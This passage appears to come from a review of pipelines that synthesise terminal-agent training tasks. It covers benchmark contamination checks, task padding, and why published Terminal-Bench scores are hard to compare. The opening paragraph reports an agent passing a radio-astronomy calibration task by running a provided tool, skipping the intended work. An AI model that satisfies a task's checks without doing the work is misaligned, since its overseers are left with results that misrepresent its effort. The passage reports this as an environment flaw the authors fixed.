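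An agent can sometimes skip the intended work without breaking any rules. In a radio astronomy task by Zou and colleagues, the agent was supposed to write a numerical calibration, but the first version of the environment included a tool that already did this. The outside agent ran the tool and passed. Neither the tests nor the success rate could have revealed the problem, because the solution was correct. In the rebuilt version, the agent had to write the calibration and revise it when the remaining errors were too large.

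### Overlap with benchmarks

If a training task closely resembles a benchmark task, the student may reproduce a memorized solution instead of working it out. All three teams checked for 13-word sequences that appeared in both training and benchmark tasks. Peng and colleagues removed any task that shared one with a Terminal-Bench task. Li and colleagues found none in samples from four rounds. Zou and colleagues found none shared between their 1,535 tasks and 3,251 test items from 12 benchmarks.

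A reworded copy would escape this check, so the last two teams also compared shorter phrases. If $A$ is the set of five-word sequences in one description and $B$ the set in the other, their similarity $J$ is the share of all these sequences that appear in both:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Identical descriptions score 1, and the highest score was below 0.009 for Recursive Synthesis and about 0.006 for TerminalHorizon. Zou and colleagues also had a language model read the 190 most similar pairs in full, and it judged none to be copies.

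These checks make direct copying unlikely but don't rule out subtler overlap. The team selected the 190 pairs from about five million by shared words, so a thoroughly reworded task might not be among them. The checks also compare only descriptions, not files or solutions. Terminal-Bench tasks are public, and a model that saw them in its own training could reproduce the central difficulty of one in a new setting.

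### Padding

A pipeline can also make a task longer without making its steps depend on one another. This is an obvious risk with LiteCoder's checklists, because the six to ten items on a checklist could be unrelated files to produce.

Recursive Synthesis measures task growth mainly by size. Between the first and last rounds, the median reference solution grew from 67 to 374 lines and from 40 to 244 commands, while the median instruction grew only from 85 to 122 words. One of the paper's automatic checks requires at least eight changed lines in the solution and twelve in the tests, but a change of that size might add a new diagnosis or just eight more files to process. Li and colleagues do reject plans that make only cosmetic changes, and the steps in the JSON task do depend on each other, since the agent has to repair the configuration before it can produce the reports.

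However, long solutions don't necessarily lead to long attempts. When Zou and colleagues ran 300 of the Recursive Synthesis tasks, the median trajectory had nine turns, and 90% had 17 or fewer. An agent can put dozens of commands into one script if it doesn't need to read the output in between. Late-round tasks can take much longer, and GPT-5.6 Sol's successful attempts at them exceeded 100 steps.

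TerminalHorizon has more safeguards against padding, since an outside agent has to show that the planned work is necessary. Its long trajectories still contain exact repeats, which made up 13.2% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's actions and 15.8% of GLM-5.2's in the sample of 100 tasks. Some repeats are useful, such as rerunning a test after a repair.

Tasks derived from a shared pool can also become more alike. Li and colleagues compared each task with the most similar other task in the same round. The median similarity rose from 0.22 in the first round to 0.46 in the last, so the later rounds add less variety than one would expect from the number of tasks.

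### Why published scores are hard to compare

Developers usually support a method of building tasks by reporting the score of a model trained on those tasks. The next table shows Terminal-Bench 2.0 results that Zou and colleagues collected.

| Training tasks | Base model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLI-Gym | Qwen3-32B | OpenHands | 19.5% |
| TerminalTraj | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Terminus-2 | 22.0% |
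| Terminal-World | Qwen3-32B | Terminus-2 | 31.5% |
| Meta-Task | Qwen3-32B | Terminus-2 | 31.8% |
| None | Qwen3.5-27B | Terminus-2 | 41.6% |
| TMax | Qwen3.6-27B | Vanillux2Agent | 42.7% |
| Recursive Synthesis | Qwen3.5-27B | Terminus-2 | 49.4% |
| TerminalHorizon | Qwen3.5-27B | Terminus-2 | 55.8% |

The base model matters more than the tasks. Qwen3.5-27B with no extra training beats the best Qwen3-32B model in the full list, which scores 33.4%. The training methods also differ, since the 49.4% for Recursive Synthesis comes from RL and the 55.8% for TerminalHorizon comes from SFT.

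Time limits can change the score of a single model by several points. Pi and colleagues reported 27.4% for Nemotron-Terminal-32B on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but Peng and colleagues got 21.35% with the default limits. Peng and colleagues attribute the gap to the time limits but didn't report a test with longer ones. Raoof and colleagues reported 25.1% for the same model, the better of its results in two harnesses.

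The same problem affects the strongest results. Zou and colleagues allowed three hours per task and up to 65,536 tokens per reply. Li and colleagues switched off the model's thinking mode and allowed 100 turns, with up to 8,192 tokens per reply. These differences could explain part of the 6.4-point gap between their models. TerminalHorizon's 14.2-point gain on version 2.0 is also uncertain, because the score before training comes from the base model's official documentation, not a run under the same conditions. The gain on version 2.1, from 46.8% to 60.7%, doesn't appear to have this problem.

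A shared test removes most of these differences. In the equal-supervision comparison described earlier, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on six datasets and gave every version the same test. Dividing the total supervision by the number of trajectories used also gives the average amount of agent text per trajectory.

| Training data | Agent tokens per trajectory | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench (partial credit) |
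|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 41.2% | 18.1% |
| OpenThoughts | 2,300 | 42.0% | 19.3% |
| Recursive Synthesis | 3,200 | 46.8% | 21.9% |
| TMax | 4,400 | 41.6% | 19.1% |
| SETA | 5,200 | 40.5% | 18.8% |
| Nemotron (skill-based tasks) | 5,800 | 39.7% | 18.3% |
| LiteCoder | 11,800 | 42.7% | 20.0% |

The five public datasets changed the Terminal-Bench score by at most 1.5 points. The skill-based Nemotron tasks slightly lowered the score, although they had greatly improved the much weaker Qwen3-8B. LiteCoder's trajectories contain about five times as much agent text as those from OpenThoughts, the short-task data that Peng and colleagues criticised. Yet LiteCoder leads OpenThoughts by only 0.7 points on each benchmark, which is within the variation between runs.

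Recursive Synthesis did clearly better than the other sources with fairly short trajectories. Its tasks may be better, but its trajectories also came from models in the student's own family, which may make them easier for the student to learn from. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have one teacher attempt the tasks from all six sources and then repeat the comparison.
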